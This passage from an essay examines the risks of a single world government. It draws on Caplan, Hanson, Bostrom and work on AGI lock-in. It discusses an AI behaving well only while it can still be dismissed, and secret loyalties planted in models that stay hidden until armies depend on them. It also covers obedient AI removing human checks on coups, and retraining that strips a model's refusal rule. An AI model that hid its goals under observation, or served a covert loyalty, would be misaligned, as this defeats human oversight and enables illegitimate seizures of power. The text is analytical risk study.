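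In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls for extreme caution about giving AIs high-stakes power that nobody can take back, and says it wants to avoid such decisions for now where possible. Goertzel likewise recommends getting a feel for how a Nanny behaves before giving it too much power. A trial would catch some faults, but an AI on trial has a reason to behave well that disappears once nobody can dismiss it.

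## What dangers would a singleton bring even without an AI takeover?

A world government without AI could go badly wrong, and so could an AI guardian that never disobeyed. Bostrom expects extra layers of bureaucracy to make some singletons slow and wasteful, but his main worry is that a singleton might turn out bad. Unlike a bad state, a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilization.

Today, other states limit the damage a bad government can do, in ways that would not constrain a bad singleton. Rivals may overtake a badly run country or invade it. Its people may leave, as about 3 million East Germans did before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Foreign inventions eventually reach it, and its reformers can point to a country where life is better.

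Suppose that each year a free state has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 1.5 per cent chance of becoming free again. In the long run, about a quarter of states will be tyrannies, because 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 1/4, but none will stay one forever. A singleton with the same 0.5 per cent yearly chance of becoming a tyranny, and no chance of recovery, would be 99 per cent likely to become one within 1,000 years. If safeguards cut the yearly chance to 0.05 per cent, the likelihood would still be 39 per cent.

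A singleton could also turn bad without a dictator, if an interest group captured it. For example, a world licensing rule might cost each of eight billion people a dollar a year and earn one industry $8 billion. Hardly anyone would spend a day fighting over a dollar, but the industry could spend billions defending the rule. Industries already do this within countries, but people can see what a national rule costs them by looking at countries without it. A worldwide rule would leave no country for comparison.

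### Why totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examines a worse kind of capture in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković (2008). A totalitarian regime, in his sense, tries to remake human nature. It has an official ideology that covers all of life and a single party that rules by terror and controls the economy and the media. An authoritarian dictatorship has more modest aims. Caplan cites estimates of about 20 million civilian deaths under the Soviets, 25 million under the Nazis and 65 million under Mao.

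None of these regimes stayed totalitarian for long, and Caplan asks whether that was luck. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy, so he could probably have ruled for life if he had attacked fewer countries.

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and they were most secure while millions of their people starved. Their successors changed the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping gave up much of Mao's system within a few years of Mao's death. Caplan thinks the hardliners could have prevented these changes by promoting only other hardliners and killing everyone they suspected,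 including Deng.

He thinks the new leaders moderated their policies mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out this knowledge, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from foreigners and falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be able to overthrow it at little risk.

A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its future leaders would have no better country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it stay stable, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid any change that might weaken us". The three warring superstates of George Orwell's *1984* would be almost as stable, since each country's elite would see only other miserable countries.

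Caplan admits that he has few cases to go on, and that the fall of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one. North Korea makes his argument about neighbours look doubtful, and suggests that a totalitarian state may not need to rule the world to last. The third generation of the Kim family now rules there, next door to one of the world's most successful countries, and the country's nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous.

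### Technology and Caplan's estimates

Caplan does not think better surveillance would do much to prolong totalitarian rule, because the Soviet government after Stalin already kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. But it could not identify secret sceptics in the party who might one day lead it. Brain scans might find them. Genetic testing might exclude people inclined to think critically, and new drugs might make people docile without making them less productive. Life extension could remove the problem of succession. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if they had stayed in perfect health.

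The evidence is mixed on whether dictators would rule much longer if they didn't age. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, in which abolishing ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only about four more years, evidently because most lose power in other ways. But Stalin and Mao were far more secure than the average dictator, and if one person ruled the world, a single ruler that secure would be enough to make the end of ageing dangerous.

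Caplan also estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. He calls his answers guesswork.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
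| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. If a single world country carries a 25 per cent risk, an overall risk of 5 per cent implies at most a 20 per cent chance that one forms. Yet Caplan writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. He may have been thinking of a looser government that leaves countries in existence. If he meant a single country, and "likely" means more than 50 per cent, his overall estimate should be above 12.5 per cent. In a 2008 Econlib post, he repeated the 5 per cent figure but advised readers not to lose sleep over it.

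Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present system, because it could stop a totalitarian world government from forming. Caplan replied that any world government will begin democratically, so the danger lies in what it later becomes. He thought it very unlikely that a country could conquer the world through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology, because modern communications would soon end its monopoly on the technology. This seems less convincing for AI now than it did in 2008, because even if ideas can spread within a day, advanced chips and the data centres that hold them take years to build.

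Totalitarian movements typically claim that the world faces some terrible evil that only great sacrifices can end. Caplan therefore argues that exaggerated fears of doom could lead people to accept a world government that later turns totalitarian. He concedes that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without drastic action.

A totalitarian singleton might not protect its subjects from other disasters. People in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin built nuclear weapons remarkably fast once he made them his first priority. Caplan concludes that totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters but sometimes better at dealing with those they take seriously.

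### How AI could preserve a regime's goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a regime could last far longer than Caplan's thousand years with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue its original goals for at least millions of years, an extreme form of lock-in, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

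The institution would first have to preserve its goals. It could store a whole mind, either a copy of a human one or an AI trained to understand the founders, and consult it about each new case. The Bible's writers, by contrast, left too little text for anyone to work out what they would think of a new technology. Computers can also correct copying errors by comparing several copies of the same data. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage, a majority vote goes wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 per cent of the time with five. Storing the copies in many places would protect the data from a fire or an earthquake.

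Keeping the AI systems loyal is harder, because they have to learn, and learning may change their goals. The institution could reset most of them often. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently, and let them debate and vote. If some line of thought kept leading the copies to doubt the founding principles, the institution could forbid it, even if that meant ending philosophy. Any moral mistake the founders made would then be very hard to correct.

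The institution would also have to survive attack. Past regimes have ended or changed for several reasons, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that each of these reasons could disappear.

| Cause of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spain and its local allies conquered the Aztec empire | A government covering the whole world |
| Ageing and death | Deng abandoned many of Mao's policies | AI that does not age, or longer human lives |
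| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | An end to major inventions, or a ruler too strong for them to matter |
| Revolt | Romania's army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 | Loyal AI in place of soldiers and police |

A singleton removes the first cause almost by definition, and AI could remove the rest. The institution would only need to watch people closely enough to stop them from building terrible weapons, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space.

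Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure that a civilization could store its goals and resist attack, but less sure that it could keep AI aligned. They are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology to do so. Staying stable for a trillion years would require leaving Earth, and powerful aliens might interfere. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to choose it.

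A government could entrench itself in steps rather than through a single decision. It might first try to secure its rule for a few decades, then use what it had learned to secure it for centuries. AI might also speed up wars and political upheavals, so even leaders who cared only about their own lifetimes would have a reason to start entrenching their rule.

Lock-in could also protect good things. A constitution might permanently guarantee human rights and elections but leave every other law open to change by vote. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability of this kind may be necessary to keep a worse regime from locking itself in.

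### Small groups with obedient AI

A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot and officials who will carry out his orders, and he may fall if they refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check on his power, even if it perfectly obeys the people who control it.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. Later models might inherit it, and it might go unnoticed until armies depended on them. A few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and might use it to overcome a much larger opposition. The paper recommends independent checks for secret loyalties, and rules that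 stop any one person from directing the most capable systems alone.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models deals with the same danger. It says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the cooperation of many people, and asks Claude to refuse to cooperate, as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This could stop an outsider or a rogue employee who had to use the ordinary model, but somebody who controlled the training could make a copy without the rule.

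Such a group might create a singleton by conquering the world, or take over an existing one. Taking over an existing one would probably be easier, because no foreign government could oppose the group, and an army of obedient machines would have no soldiers who could change their minds.

### Regulation, stagnation and decay

Hanson's objections apply even to a world government that nobody abuses. In *The World Forager Elite*, he argues that regulators copy one another, as they did with the radio spectrum, because an official who departs from the international consensus gets far more blame when something goes wrong. He thinks this has led most countries to over-regulate aircraft. He also writes that in early 2020 health authorities nearly everywhere suddenly adopted lockdowns and masks, and rejected ideas such as deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines.

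Countries differed more than this suggests. Sweden avoided a general lockdown, and British researchers infected volunteers with the coronavirus in 2021. But these exceptions support Hanson's wider argument that the world needs more policy experiments. Other countries could learn from Sweden and Britain without taking the same risks, and a single world health authority might have forbidden both.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson raises a slower danger, that a world government might decay over time. Large computer programs become harder to change as programmers add features, because each addition makes the parts depend more on one another. Eventually the owners usually replace them with new programs. Legal systems grow more tangled in a similar way, and older companies tend to grow more slowly. Yet an industry with many competing companies keeps improving, because new companies replace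 those that decline. Hanson leaves open whether global governance would be more like an industry or a single company.

If a world tyranny is like a company, it might eventually decay and collapse, but its subjects would have no healthy society outside to help them rebuild. The regime might also avoid decay by banning change. Computer programs decay largely because users want new features and the hardware changes, and a regime willing to stagnate could do without both.

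Hanson once thought that a world government would be too incompetent to last. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. A world futarchy whose goal was to survive as long as possible while keeping its residents happy might suppress every rival and let a comfortable humanity slowly die out. No country has adopted futarchy, so nobody knows whether it would be that effective.

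*Dangers of Competent Governance* makes the related argument that a strong government could preserve customs that make a society less likely to survive. Governments used to be too weak to prevent competition between societies, which tended to eliminate such customs. Hanson worries that these customs could persist, whereas Bostrom fears that competition will eliminate art, leisure and perhaps consciousness because they too make survival less likely. Both could be right, because a custom that weakens a society may be wasteful or may make life there worth living.

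Hanson also doubts that the world needs so much government. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he complains that Bostrom, in his paper of the same name, looks for new reasons to want stronger governance but says almost nothing about its disadvantages. Hanson had seen no data to support the common belief that small groups can do more and more damage, and he quotes Sandberg, who had not found a strong trend either. By Sandberg's reckoning, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large teams to support them. This is fair criticism of anyone who claims that the trend already exists, but it is weaker against Bostrom, because he is worried about a technology that nobody has invented yet, and a single such invention could be enough.

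### Would diversity and limits help?

Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies within it, so that people could compare them and learn from their mistakes. This would answer much of Hanson's argument about regulation, but it depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge.

In China, the fate of two local farming experiments depended on who ruled in Beijing. In 1961, after the famine, leaders in Anhui province let families manage their own plots of land again, but Mao stopped the experiment the next year. In 1978, some villagers in Anhui secretly divided their land among families. This time the national leaders came to tolerate the change, and family farming spread across the country.

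Federal limits are meant to prevent this by giving provinces rights that the centre cannot cancel. They would work better if no single official controlled the army, as in Deudney's plan for dividing authority over nuclear weapons. A right to secede would protect provinces more strongly than either measure. Caplan argues that having more independent countries raises the chance that one will become free and make the others look bad. But a province that could leave and arm itself would bring back the rivalry that the singleton was supposed to end.

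Narrow mandates would help against over-regulation, since a body responsible only for weapons of mass destruction could not regulate aircraft. One reader of *Will World Government Rot?* recommends a world government that deals with planetary threats, guarantees human rights and leaves nearly everything else to others. But the limits might not last. Caplan imagines countries putting economic pressure on those that refuse to join a broad environmental treaty, and thinks the agency enforcing it could eventually grow into a political union. A narrow mandate also offers little protection from a coup, because a usurper could ignore the mandate and keep the weapons.

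### The danger of war on the way

Creating a singleton, especially by force, could cause the kind of war it was meant to prevent. Bostrom adds that trying to stop a singleton from forming can be dangerous too.

China's first unification gives some idea of how destructive uniting the world by force could be. The state of Qin conquered its last six major rivals between 230 and 221 BC, after generations of war. Ancient historians claimed that 400,000 soldiers died after a single battle in 260 BC, though this is probably an exaggeration. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, and another civil war followed before the Han dynasty established a more lasting order. A war of unification today could be even deadlier because some states have nuclear weapons.

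A country that expects to lose its independence may fight even if it will probably be defeated. A rival about to gain overwhelming military superiority might promise to treat it well, but nobody could make the rival keep that promise once it could defeat any threat to its supremacy. Some states fight over territory for the same reason, because they cannot commit to a bargain.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly argue that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and then by bombing its data centres. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter such attempts. It might, but a state that hid its progress well, or misjudged a rival's, could still start a war.

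Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that rivals might avoid this by jointly designing an AI to enforce a compromise between them. As with Assadi's treaty bots, both sides would have to trust the AI and give it power before either was strong enough to dictate terms. Even a peaceful union would probably go through a dangerous period when its members had given up some weapons but the new authority was still too weak to protect them.

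### When would the risk be worth taking?

The case for a singleton depends on whether it would prevent more catastrophes than it caused. The following calculation illustrates this comparison over ten centuries and is not meant as a forecast.

Suppose that without a singleton every century carries the one in six risk that Toby Ord estimates for this one. Humanity's chance of surviving all ten is then (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent. Suppose that a singleton would cut the risk to 1 per cent per century. The chance of survival is then 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. If p is the chance that the singleton becomes permanently terrible, and this is as bad as extinction, the singleton is worth creating when

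(1 − p) × 0.904 > 0.162

This means that p must be below about 82 per cent. Even a very risky singleton would then be the better choice.

The result changes greatly if the danger is temporary. Jebari and Adler discuss the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk of extinction will be low. If the risk would fall to 1 per cent a century after the first century even without a singleton, humanity's chance of survival without one is 5/6 × 0.99^9, or about 76 per cent. The break-even value of p then drops to 16 per cent.

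| Risk without a singleton | Survival without one | Survival with one | Break-even chance of permanent tyranny | Break-even if creating it also has a 10% chance of causing a fatal war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six in every century | 16% | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| One in six for five centuries, then 1% | 38% | 90% | 58% | 53% |
| One in six for one century, then 1% | 76% | 90% | 16% | 6% |

The survival figures for the singleton leave out tyranny and the war that might create it. Over 1,000 years, a break-even point of 82 per cent corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 580 each year that the singleton becomes permanently terrible, and a break-even point of 16 per cent to about 1 in 5,800. Caplan's 25 per cent would rule out a singleton if the danger lasts one century, but not if it lasts five. His figure fits the calculation only roughly, because he counts regimes that last 1,000 years and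 then fall, but leaves out permanent regimes that are terrible without being totalitarian.

The calculation assumes that the singleton would start work at once and would reduce the risk to 1 per cent. Ord attributes more than half of his one-in-six estimate to AI that is not aligned with human values. A singleton could take its time building AI but could still make mistakes, and a tyrant whose officials were afraid to bring him bad news might make more.

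The calculation also puts the risk of permanent tyranny without a singleton at zero, which is too low if small groups can use AI to seize power. If the risk is instead 10 per cent, the lowest break-even point rises from 16 to 24 per cent.

How bad tyranny is compared with extinction matters even more. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If it were twice as bad, with both measured against a free future, every break-even point in the fourth column would halve, and the lowest would be 8 per cent. If permanent tyranny were only half as bad as extinction, the break-even points would be double the figures in the column. The lowest would then be 32 per cent and the other two would exceed 100 per cent, so in those two cases a singleton would be worth creating even if it were certain to become a tyranny.

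If the danger passes after a century, a singleton that lasted 100 years would save as many lives as a permanent one. Its rulers would also have 900 fewer years in which to become tyrants, provided they gave up power on time.
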